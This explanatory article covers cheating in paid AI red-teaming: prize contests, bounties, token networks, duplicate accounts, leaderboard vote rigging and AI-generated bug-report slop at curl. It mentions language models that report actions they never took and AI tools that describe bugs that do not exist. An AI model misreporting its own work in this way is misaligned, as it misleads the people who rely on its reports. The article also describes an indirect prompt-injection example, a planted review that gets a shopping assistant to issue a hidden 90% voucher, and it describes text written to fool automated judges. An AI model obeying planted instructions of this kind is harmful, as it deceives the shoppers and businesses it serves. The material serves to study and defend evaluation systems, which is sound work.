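# Cheating in paid AI red-teaming: bots, faked results and how platforms verify attacks

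## What is incentive-paid red-teaming?

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail or break its rules to find weaknesses. AI developers do some of this with their own staff and also pay outsiders to do it, in cash, points or crypto tokens. The outsiders' payment usually depends on results, which makes the red-teaming incentive-paid. For example, a participant may earn money for getting a chatbot to reveal a secret, but generally earns nothing for failed attempts. This encourages participants to work hard, but also gives some of them a reason to seek the reward without doing the work.

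Developers can test a model against a fixed list of known attacks, but such lists become outdated. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to the defence they face. Gray Swan (2024), a security company that runs red-teaming contests, similarly argues that nobody can predict what will happen when a model goes public, so it helps to have a crowd attack it in a controlled setting first. Gray Swan sells this service, but the results of its contests support the argument. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed one contest in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models and succeeded against every one. The prize pool was $40,000, or less than five dollars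 per successful attack. Open contests also attract people a security team would be unlikely to consider hiring. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne (Jeremy Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

### One submission, from attempt to payment

Imagine a contest whose target is a shopping assistant for a made-up bakery. The assistant reads customer reviews, answers shoppers' questions and can issue discount vouchers, though never for more than 10%. A break is an attack that makes the target model do what the contest defines as a failure. Here the organiser defines the failure like this: after reading a review that the attacker wrote, the assistant issues a 90% voucher and does not mention it to the shopper. (Security researchers call this kind of attack an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants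 instructions in material that the AI will read while working for someone else.)

A participant, Mara, writes eleven reviews without getting the voucher, which appears after the twelfth. All twelve reviews are attempts, and nobody has judged them yet. She then presses a button to request judgement, which turns the twelfth attempt into a submission, meaning an attempt that a participant hands in for payment.

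In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 were successful attacks. Participants saw the model's reply before choosing whether to submit, yet about seven in eight submissions failed. Some of those failures probably came from people trying their luck, but the rate suggests that honest participants are often wrong about what counts as a successful attack.

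An automated judge, which is a program or language model, then decides whether a submission counts as a break. Most scenarios in that contest had two judges. A conventional program checked the action, which in Mara's case means whether the assistant actually called the voucher tool with a value of 90%. A language model then read the assistant's final reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the submission had to score above 7 on each. Organisers have good reason to automate this job, since a human reviewer spending five minutes on each of the 67,634 submissions would need more than 5,600 hours.

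If the judge rejects Mara's attempt, she may be able to appeal. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in spring 2025, participants could ask experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute for a human ruling. Part of the prize money came from pools of $15,000, which Gray Swan divided among all the breaks in a given period. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks earn $5 each. Participants were paid only once their winnings reached $100, and smaller sums carried over to later contests. At $5 per break, Mara would need nineteen more breaks after this one to receive a payout.

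### Four ways of paying

Mara entered a prize contest, in which many people compete over a set period for a fixed pot. The current example is Gray Swan's relaunched Arena. Kahn reported in October 2026 that its largest competition yet offered $300,000 and was sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn also reported that Gray Swan would release new attack scenarios each week until early November. The attacks take place in simulated environments that the company builds and monitors.

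A bounty is a standing offer to pay for individual findings. In March, OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty for safety problems in its own products (OpenAI, 2026). Participants write reports, and OpenAI's staff assess them. The public programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. For certain kinds of harm, OpenAI instead runs private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. Software companies paid for security bugs in this way long before chatbots, so much of the evidence on bounty abuse comes from software.

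Token networks replace the single payer with a market. The main example is Bittensor, a blockchain network made up of subnets, each devoted to one kind of work. Participants called miners submit work, and validators' scores determine how many tokens each miner receives. (Mining here does not mean adding blocks to a blockchain.) Miners also pay a non-refundable registration fee. Of the new tokens in each subnet, Bittensor assigns 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator. Aurelius runs a red-teaming subnet on Bittensor. According to its *Protocol Architecture*, miners look for prompts that draw unsafe, biased or deceptive answers from a model, and validators check what they find. There is little public evidence of how well this design works.

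The fourth arrangement gives people points for rating models. Perle Labs awards points for labelling data and evaluating AI outputs, and promised to make the points convertible into crypto rewards. It reported that contributors completed more than 1.7 million tasks in under two months of testing. Yupp gave people credits for comparing chatbots' answers, which they could exchange for cryptocurrency or cash, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Yupp signed up 1.3 million users but shut down within a year of launch, according to Failory's *When judging AI became a job*.

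Rating models for pay is evaluation rather than red-teaming, because raters give opinions and don't try to make the model fail. Evidence from rating platforms is still useful because they also give small rewards to many strangers, which attracts bots, duplicate accounts and careless clicking. Ratings are harder to verify than attacks. An organiser can rerun Mara's attack and see whether the voucher appears, but there is no equivalent test for whether somebody truly preferred one answer to another. Perle Labs therefore relies on samples with known answers, agreement between contributors, or expert review.

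### Who keeps the record of the attack

Mara attacked the bakery assistant through the organiser's website, so the organiser's servers recorded every message and reply. This is hosted evidence, a record of the attack made by the platform's own servers. Mara cannot forge the voucher because she never had control of the record. She could still open a second account, use a script, submit an attack that a friend found, or get the automated judge to pass a reply that doesn't meet the criteria.

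Gray Swan's rules for its 2025 challenge addressed many of the remaining ways to cheat. The company allowed one registration per person, banned automation tools and told participants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the event. It also required the model itself to produce most of the harmful content, so typing the forbidden text and having the model repeat it did not count. Gray Swan did not need a rule against forged transcripts because it counted only submissions made through its own platform.

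Now suppose that Mara ran the assistant on her own computer and emailed the organiser a transcript. She could have written the assistant's half herself, used a different model from the one she names, or left out the two hundred tries that failed. When the participant supplies the evidence, the payer has to find out whether the exchange took place at all.

Bounty reports usually start from this position, which is one reason payers value a proof of concept (a working demonstration that others can run). When OpenAI raised the top payout in its software security bounty to $172,000, it added bonuses for high-quality reports. The company said a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

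Aurelius also relies on evidence from the participant. The miner runs the prompt, collects the model's response, scores it with automated tools and submits the lot together with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Aurelius says the hash guarantees reproducibility, which is too strong. A hash can show that nobody changed the record after the miner made the fingerprint, but an invented response has a perfectly good hash too. The real protection comes afterwards, when validators run the same prompt on the same model. (Trishool, another Bittensor subnet, takes only the prompt from the miner and has validators run it, so there is no miner's transcript to fake.)

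The two kinds of evidence sometimes overlap. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, a guide for companies that buy red-teaming through its bounty platform, recommends a dedicated test environment that logs what researchers do, which gives a bounty-style engagement hosted evidence. Hosted evidence is also only as trustworthy as the host. In a token network, the validator who runs the attack is another stranger working for tokens, so a payer has less reason to trust the validator's record than a log on its own server.

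### What a payer has to establish

The organiser may want to know five things before paying Mara. A check that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

1. **The attack works.** The model really did what the submission shows, and would do it again. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so payers have to decide how reliable is reliable enough. OpenAI requires attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time. In one of its challenges, Gray Swan required success in every test case, and about 7% of submissions passed.
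2. **It meets the criteria.** Mara's voucher might be real but worth only 9%, or the assistant might have told the shopper all about it. Either way something happened, and neither is a break.
3. **It is new.** Payers mean different things by this. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge counted one break per user, model and target behaviour, so many people could earn money from the same idea. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 only for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biological safety questions.
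4. **It matters.** HackerOne's example price list runs from $500 for a low-severity finding to $7,000 for a critical one. OpenAI pays nothing for a jailbreak that merely makes a model rude or yields information that a search engine would find easily. Severity is a matter of judgement, and re-running the attack won't settle it.
5. **The claimant is one eligible person who found it.** A perfect transcript of a serious, original attack says nothing about whether the same person is also collecting under four other names, or whether somebody else did the work.

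Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one person or group controls and presents as separate people. They are most useful when the payer rewards each person separately. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, for instance, set aside $100 for each of the first 50 newcomers to score a break, so a returning player could gain by posing as a newcomer. Farming means collecting rewards in bulk through repetitive or scripted activity that has little value to the payer. It often involves Sybil accounts, but a single account can do it. Recall, a platform for ranking AI systems, reported removing both "farming rings" and other flagged accounts before a token payout.

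Any check can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance means paying for a submission that does not meet the criteria, while a false rejection means refusing one that does, or penalising an honest participant. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the organiser of the bakery contest raised the language model's pass mark from 7 to 9, fewer bad submissions would get through, but more good ones would fail. Dziemian and colleagues based their mark of 7 on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data, so it is only a reasonable guess at the right balance.

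Appeals help with only one of these errors. Mara will complain if the judge wrongly refuses her break, but she has no reason to complain if it wrongly accepts one. Her rivals might, but contest rules can hide her submission from them. A platform that finds its mistakes mainly through appeals will learn of many false rejections but few false acceptances.

### Fraud, mistakes and loopholes

A submission can be undeserving of payment without being dishonest. Fraud requires deception. Mara commits fraud if she knows that the transcript is fake, or that her five accounts belong to one person, and presents them as something else. Another participant might read the assistant's reply, "I've issued your 90% voucher", and submit it in good faith. Language models sometimes report actions that they never took. If the assistant never called the voucher tool, the submission is false, but the participant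 has made an honest error. The transcript from that honest error can look identical to a fake one.

Low-quality work is a separate problem. The attack may be real and the participant sincere, but the finding is trivial or just another variation on a known trick. Aurelius' *Miners* offers no reward for low-effort submissions. This is more sensible than banning people for them, which would punish beginners, whom an open crowd is partly meant to include.

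Some participants follow the rules exactly, but the rules reward the wrong thing. HackerOne suggests fixed prices for some safety failures, such as $250 for a prompt that generates an image containing blood. Someone who gets a picture of a blood donation has arguably earned the $250, but the buyer has learned nothing. The participant hasn't lied, so the remedy is a better rule, not an investigation. Organisers can't foresee every such gap, so some keep some discretion. For a small contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, Gray Swan reserved the right to interpret its rules "in the spirit of a fair competition". That protects the prize money, but a participant who followed the wording to the letter can still lose the prize.

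## How do bots and duplicate accounts collect rewards?

Suppose the bakery contest is short of participants, so the organiser offers $5 to anyone who registers and sends the assistant ten messages. Mara does this once and earns $5. Somebody with a hundred accounts and a script earns $500, and the organiser gets the same ten messages a hundred times.

Bots and duplicate accounts collect rewards most easily when the payer rewards something a script can repeat, such as signing up or clicking. If the payer rewards referrals, people can refer their own spare accounts. A prize for breaking a model requires a working attack, but a second account may be able to submit the same attack again.

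People also register fraudulent accounts with AI companies to collect free trials or credits. Okta, which sells login software, describes a grey market, partly supplied by these accounts, where access to AI models sells for 70–90% below the subscription price.

### When does a duplicate account pay for itself?

A duplicate account is worth opening if:

survival probability × reward > cost of the account

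The survival probability is the chance that the platform has not caught the account by the time it pays. The cost covers whatever the farmer needs to get and run the account, such as a phone number or a service that solves CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs).

Suppose the reward is $5 and 40% of duplicate accounts escape detection. Each account then brings in $2 on average. If accounts cost $0.50, the farmer makes $1.50 on each, even though the platform catches most of them. At $3 per account, the farmer would lose $1 on each and have no reason to open any. To make farming unprofitable at $0.50 per account, the platform would have to catch over 90% of the accounts.

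Mara has to pay the higher cost too. If the platform never removes her by mistake, she still makes $2, down from $4.50. She may decide that $2 isn't worth an evening, or she may not have what the platform asks for.

Farming becomes more attractive when an account can earn repeatedly. If the platform pays $5 every week and a duplicate account has a 40% chance of getting through each week, the account will collect an average of two-thirds of a payment (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on), or $3.33, before the platform removes it. The $3 account that lost a dollar on average when it could earn only once now makes 33 cents. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, says farmers can also keep a stock of old accounts and use them in one scheme after another, which spreads the cost further.

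An account also only has to last until the payout. Castle describes a case from June 2026, when a song by Malcolm Todd briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart and the prediction market Kalshi settled its bets accordingly. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but this came too late to affect the bets. There is no public proof that anybody who bet on the song also bought the streams.

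### What happened at Recall

Recall, the platform for ranking AI systems, ran into large-scale farming. It gave people points called fragments for social media tasks, memes and referrals, and also planned to award points for voting on competitions between AI systems and predicting the winners. Anyone who referred a newcomer received a bonus worth 10% of all the points the newcomer ever earned. Most of these tasks are easy to automate, and the referral bonus gave farmers an extra 10% for referring their own accounts.

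A good score in one of Recall's games could be poor evidence of effort. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, participants guessed whether it would beat 50 other models at skills such as hiding messages from readers or refusing harmful requests. Recall counted 158,175 "humans" who made 7.8 million predictions, of which 65.9% were correct. GPT-5 won 65.8% of the match-ups, so a script that picked it every time would have been about as accurate as the participants overall.

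The points became valuable in October 2025, when Recall used them to decide who would receive its new crypto token in a giveaway, known as an airdrop. The top 250,000 "human" users on the points leaderboard qualified, as did some builders, promoters and users of partner projects. To remove duplicates, Recall brought in Human Passport, a company that checks whether accounts belong to distinct people. Human Passport looked for signs of duplication, such as synchronised activity and shared funding, and removed accounts when several methods indicated that they were duplicates. Borderline accounts stayed on the list, but their owners needed an identity score of 20 to claim any tokens.

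*How Recall transformed its community from points to long term stakers*, a case study by Fuul, the company that ran the claims website, reports over 900,000 participants, more than 300,000 Sybil accounts filtered out and 79,645 claimants. These figures are only a rough guide because Fuul was advertising its own product, and its breakdown of claimants adds up to 83,502 rather than 79,645. Fuul also credits the filtering to the identity score, which Recall says only borderline accounts needed. Neither Recall's announcement nor Human Passport's guide for claimants, *Recall + Fuul*, gives a total to check against.

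Even if Fuul's totals are right, more than 79,645 of the 900,000 participants may have been honest. Recall limited the places for ordinary users to 250,000, so several hundred thousand accounts probably missed out because they ranked too low. Others may have thought the tokens weren't worth claiming. Users had to lock up their tokens for a year to keep their full allocation, and more than half of the claimants chose to take only 10% immediately.

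In the comments under Recall's announcement, some people were furious about being left out. One complained that Recall had promised them 70 tokens and then changed the number to zero. Another said they had completed every task and were still not eligible. It's hard to tell whether Recall wrongly excluded them, since a farmer it had caught would post much the same complaint as an honest user.

Other token giveaways, unrelated to AI, faced similar problems. Nansen, a blockchain analytics firm, cut the list for the Linea network from 1,297,203 addresses to 780,243, a reduction of 40%. It says it preferred to miss some duplicates rather than exclude genuine users. t3rn's *BRN to TRN Airdrop* reports that the largest group of accounts had too little activity for t3rn to judge, often just one or two actions. t3rn thought many were probably genuine newcomers, but they still had to verify their identity.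 After the zkSync network's giveaway, Human Passport found that ten wallets had received almost 11 million tokens from clusters of 400 to 1,400 other wallets.

Yupp paid people credits for rating AI models' answers. Its founder, Pankaj Gupta, said it closed for commercial reasons. The main one was a lack of "product market fit", according to AI Directory.

### How many votes does it take to move a ranking?

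Duplicate accounts can also be worth money on platforms that don't pay for them. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site then reveals the names. Developers benefit from a high rank, and people who bet on the ranking may too. Castle points to a bet on the prediction market Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, which will pay out based on who tops Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31.

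*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many votes a cheat would need to promote a model on a leaderboard. The researchers ran simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes and did not interfere with the live site. An attacker first has to work out which answer comes from the model they want to promote, and the researchers found that a simple classifier could usually do this with over 95% accuracy. The simulated attacker then voted for that model whenever it seemed to appear.

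Moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 903 votes in six of eight cases, and 1,236 and 3,125 in the other two. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes to begin with. The lowest one tested rose four places with 381 votes.

However, most of the attacker's prompts bring up other models, because the site chooses the pairs at random. The 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts. This gives the site an opportunity to make the attack expensive, as the researchers' cost formula shows:

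total cost = (accounts needed × cost per account) + (actions × cost per action) + cost of the classifier

On a site without defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the only significant expense is the classifier, at about $440. If the site limits each account to 100 prompts, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts, which would cost $1,030 at $0.50 each or $6,180 at $3 each.

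Huang and colleagues thought the best way to raise the cost per account was to make people log in with an existing identity, such as a phone number or social media profile. The site could also require a CAPTCHA for each vote or reject previously used prompts. Rejecting old prompts would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, which would add at least $6,900 to the cost of 3,127 votes.

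Looking for unusual voters worked less well. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking. The site could try to catch these attackers by publishing a slightly wrong ranking for them to copy, but this would also mislead honest readers.

Arena already had bot protection and rate limits and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, so the $440 figure is not the cost of attacking Arena. When the paper came out, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

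*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes more efficient attacks. Arena gives each model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also shift the target model's position. The researchers used this to promote the target with every vote, rather than just the 1% or so that involve it. In their simulations, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

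Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that in a set of about 100,000 Arena votes, many models could rise two or three places if an attacker manipulated under 2% of the votes. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so a similar move on Arena's text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, might take up to 100,000. The researchers recommend verified logins and limits on how many comparisons people can view without voting. But they also found that supporters can raise a model's rank with honest votes by choosing prompts that favor it. For example, they can write only in Hungarian if the model is unusually good at it. This kind of attack raised some models by as many as 15 places.

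Some studies report far smaller numbers, but they measure how fragile a ranking is rather than how easily a voter could change it. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that adding nine votes to a set of 57,477 could change first place. Researchers at MIT and IBM changed first place by removing two votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both cases the top two models were almost tied, and the researchers could choose which comparisons to add or remove, while ordinary voters can't choose which models they see. In a separate ranking of models that interpret images, Oyarhoseini and colleagues couldn't change first place even by adding 5% more votes.

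On platforms that pay people to rate models, users who click at random to collect credits cast low-quality votes, which can distort the rankings even if they don't mean to. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can move up to five places if 10% of votes are malicious or low-quality.

All of these results come from simulations or past data. Examples of bots overwhelming a live voting site have to come from outside AI evaluation. The social news site Digg, for instance, closed its open beta in March 2026 after bots manipulated its posts, comments and votes. It had already banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to the OECD's *AI Bots Force Digg to Shut Down Open Beta and Downsize Team* (2026).

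### Can a platform check that every account is a different person?

The most direct way to stop duplicates is to ask for an identity document, because a second passport is much harder to get than a second email address. But this excludes people without papers and puts off those who don't want to send a passport scan to a website they barely know. There is also a market in ready-made accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* surveys sites that claim to sell accounts that have already passed identity checks.

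A personhood score is more flexible because it combines several weaker kinds of evidence. In the Recall giveaway, a government ID earned 20 points, which was enough on its own. A Binance account (15 points) and a biometric check (5) together were also enough, while a phone number earned only 1.5. People with a long history on the Ethereum blockchain could pass without showing any documents. Newcomers had fewer options, and Human Passport warned that its ID checks were overloaded and might get stuck. If somebody steals biometric data, people can't replace their fingerprints.

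A third option is a deposit that participants lose if the platform catches them cheating. A $4 deposit would turn the farmer's $1.50 profit on each $0.50 account into an average loss of $0.90, because the platform catches 60% of the accounts and the farmer would lose an average of $2.40 in deposits per account created. Mara would get her $4 back unless the platform wrongly accused her. But the deposit has to grow with the reward. With the same survival rate, a platform would need a deposit of about $66 to keep the farmer from profiting on a $100 reward, and many honest people couldn't spare that.

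Even a perfect check would leave one large gap, as shown by Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give each person exactly one account. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, covers the network from 2019 to 2022. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles in two minutes, at the same time. The puzzles kept out bots during that period, and the shared schedule made it very difficult for one person to run more than two or three accounts. Participants could earn $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work.

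Idena also held back 20% of each account's earnings as a deposit. Withdrawing the deposit cancelled the account's verified status, so buying an account was risky because the seller could still withdraw the money and leave the buyer with an unverified account. Operators got around this by recruiting real people to solve the puzzles, keeping the secret keys to the recruits' accounts and collecting the rewards. The researchers call these operators "puppeteers". One in Indonesia had more than 1,400 paid accounts, and photographs showed children taking part in an Egyptian operation.

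The researchers examined all 31 groups that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. Every group showed signs that its operator held the participants' keys, such as accounts acting at the same moment and sending their earnings to the same place. Transfers between the groups suggested that 23 operators ran all 31. By May 2022, these operators controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

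Blockchain records can't show what people agreed to or how much cash they received, so some apparent puppets may have been willing partners. The authors also have a stake in Idena. Nikulin founded it, and both he and Berman hold its tokens. That gives them little reason to exaggerate its failure, although the findings help justify the redesign that followed.

Idena's checks made accounts more expensive, but each took only a little of a person's time, and operators could find people to do the work for less than the reward. The accounts were also likely to survive, because a real person had passed each test. Personhood scores that count Idena verification can have the same weakness. In the Recall giveaway, Human Passport awarded 9.7 points for a verified Idena identity, almost half of what a borderline user needed.

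A red-teaming organiser who pays for original breaks may not mind if one person employs thirty others to find them. But the same arrangement is a serious problem if the organiser counts votes, wants thirty independent opinions or pays a bonus to each newcomer. For example, an operator who paid a stranger $14 to take part and collected Gray Swan's $100 newcomer prize would keep $86.

Platforms can reduce the damage by giving less weight to accounts that behave alike, whoever owns them. Jay Baxter, whose team runs a crowdsourced rating system, says it may treat people with very similar rating histories as one person. This makes duplicate accounts less valuable without identity checks, but honest people who happen to agree with one another also lose influence.

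## How are attack results faked?

A person can cheat with a single account. Mara could enter the bakery contest once, under her own name, and collect money for a result she never achieved. How she could do it depends mostly on who keeps the record of the attack and what the organiser checks.

### Four kinds of false result

A participant can report an attack that never happened. This works only when the participant supplies the evidence, as with the transcript Mara emailed to the organiser. Bug bounties are especially vulnerable because a language model can now write a convincing bug report in minutes. The sender may not know the report is false, since a chatbot asked to find bugs can describe ones that don't exist.

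In other cases the conversation is real, but the participant supplied the harmful part. Mara tells the assistant to repeat the sentence "Here is your 90% voucher", and it does. Hosted evidence doesn't prevent this, because the organiser's log really does contain those words. The trick fails if a program also checks for the voucher itself. (A participant can also write text meant to fool the automated judge itself.)

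A third possibility is that the attack works but isn't a new discovery by the person claiming it. Mara may have copied it from a friend, or changed a few words in one successful review and submitted it as five separate breaks. Suppose Gray Swan's $15,000 pool had no limit on repeats and was already split among 3,000 breaks, at $5 each. By turning one break into five, Mara would collect about $25 instead of $5, and the extra $20 would come out of the other participants' winnings.

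An organiser can't detect copying or splitting from a record of the attack, whoever keeps it, because everything in the record is true. The organiser has to compare the submission with other people's, and even a close match doesn't prove copying. Willy Tarreau, a software developer quoted by Willison (2026), said the Linux kernel's security list had begun to receive duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. Different people were finding the same bugs with similar AI tools. How much an organiser should care about copies depends on whether it pays for novelty.

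Finally, a result can come from memorised answers. If the organiser pays for programs that find attacks automatically, and tests them on ten bakery scenarios it has already published, Mara's program could just contain one working attack for each scenario. The vouchers would appear and the organiser's logs would be genuine, but the program couldn't find an attack on an eleventh bakery. This faking is possible whenever participants know the test in advance, even if the organiser runs every test itself.

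The detailed cases below come from software bug bounties and contests between AI agents, not from paid AI red-teaming. They show the kinds of faking that payment encourages, but not how common faking is in AI red-teaming.

Figures on accepted and rejected submissions can't fill that gap. According to Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), valid reports of AI vulnerabilities on HackerOne rose 222% while the number of programmes covering AI systems doubled, but a count of valid reports doesn't show how many others were faked. A count of rejected reports wouldn't be much better, because genuine attempts also fail. Most submissions failed in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, even though participants had no way to forge the record.

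### The curl bug bounty

The best-documented case of invented findings comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. In April 2019 curl began offering money, through HackerOne, for reports of vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit). Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* gives final totals of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Another organisation, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards, so curl's maintainers lost time, but no money, to bad reports.

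Most reports to curl's bug bounty were wrong long before AI became the main problem. According to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), 65.3% of the reports received by October 2024 were not even bugs. Some people ran an automated scanner on curl's website or mail server and insisted that the output deserved a reward. After six years of the bounty, Stenberg counted 520 reports, of which 78 were confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 were ordinary bugs. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-generated reports.

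In earlier years, over 15% of reports had identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed the large volume of AI slop, but the other reports had got worse too, and he presumed that AI had also misled the people who submitted them. He also thought that earlier researchers might already have found the easy bugs.

Even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a Swedish news report quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

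Before they stopped paying for reports, the maintainers banned people who submitted slop, ridiculed them in public, and published the reports, including the bad ones. They also used HackerOne's reputation system and programme settings, but Stenberg found these insufficient. Some people suggested charging a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected this because international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

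In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, bringing its total for the year to 20. Some of the seven described real bugs and took quite a while to deal with, but none described a vulnerability. Bugcrowd, another company that runs bug bounties, later wrote that none of the 20 was a vulnerability, but in his January 16 newsletter Stenberg said this only about the seven.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on January 31. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the explanation, but it can't be the only cause, because HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that pay bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers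 had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg didn't know why curl had suffered more.

Ending payment seemed to work at first. By late February the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026). But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and he wondered whether the people sending slop just hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying.

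The reports came back in larger numbers than ever, but now most were good. The table uses figures from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and his January announcement.

| Period | Rate of reports (2025 = 100) | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Did curl offer payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Under 50 | Over 15% | Yes |
| 2025 | 100 | Under 5% | Yes |
| April 2026 | About 200 | 15–16% | No |

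In April, curl was receiving one report every 20 hours, a pace that would match the 520 reports of the bounty's first six years in 14 months. Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, although nearly every report now involved AI. When somebody asked what curl had changed to improve the quality, he credited changes in the tools and said curl had changed nothing.

The payment stopped and the tools improved within a few weeks of each other, so it's impossible to tell how much of the slop people sent for money. The case does show that people will send a project huge numbers of reports without being offered a reward.

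It also shows why a confirmation rate can mislead. Of every 100 reports in 2025, over 95 were not vulnerabilities. By April 2026, about 200 reports were arriving in the same length of time, and roughly 170 of them were not vulnerabilities. There were more unconfirmed reports, even though the overall quality of reports had improved. Many of the unconfirmed reports were still useful, since about 43% of reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs.

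Good reports can overwhelm a small team too. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. From October 26 they asked people to file all but the most serious reports in public, where outsiders could help assess them. By November 2026 they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as during the entire paid bounty.

That month, curl also provided an unusually clean test of how often an AI tool is wrong, because nobody stood to collect a bounty. The project had signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, which reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the suggested fix for the last would have created the vulnerability it warned about. curl had recently raised its standards, which accounts for some of the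 rejections. Still, a participant who sent the same 45 claims to a paying programme might have looked like a fraud.

### The surge in bug reports in 2026

Other projects and platforms also received far more reports in 2026. Several platforms date the increase to February, when more capable AI models arrived, according to Ng (2026) in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. HackenProof, a bounty platform for crypto projects, averaged about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. Its rival Immunefi reported a 136% rise over the first nine months of the year. These totals include real vulnerabilities, duplicates and nonsense, so they measure workload rather than the amount of faking.

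In March, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from traditional researchers. However, a queue contains only the reports waiting for review, so it can grow quickly even when arrivals rise only a little. Suppose a platform has 100 reports waiting and can review 100 a day. If arrivals rise from 100 to 116 a day, the queue will reach 436 after three weeks, an increase of 336%. Arrivals at Bugcrowd may have risen by far more than 16%, but the company didn't say.

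According to Bugcrowd, some of the bad reports came from beginners who let AI agents look for bugs and didn't check the results. Others came from automated systems that sent nearly identical reports in bulk. Still others came from security companies that were training their own AI systems. These companies sent vague reports from multiple accounts, then used Bugcrowd's verdicts to teach their systems which findings count as valid.

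These companies wanted verdicts on their reports because they could use them to improve their systems. Rejections were useful too, so refusing to pay for bad reports wouldn't discourage them. The same could happen in AI red-teaming, where an organiser's rulings on thousands of attempted breaks would be useful training data for anyone building an automated attacker.

Bugcrowd responded with permanent bans for submission farming. It also began reviewing any account that sent ten invalid reports in a row, and suspending it for 30 days if the cause was unchecked AI output. Ten invalid reports in a row don't prove bad faith. If each of an honest researcher's reports has a 15% chance of being valid, about the average at curl in its better years, there is a 20% chance that the first ten will all be invalid. Bugcrowd's rule at least requires somebody to look at the account before suspending it.

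Cosmos, which develops shared software for a group of blockchains, reported the same trend but gave no numbers. When it announced changes to its bounty policy, it said that advances in AI had led researchers to submit more reports that break its rules. It asked for a working demonstration with every report and warned that it might remove people who repeatedly send poor ones.

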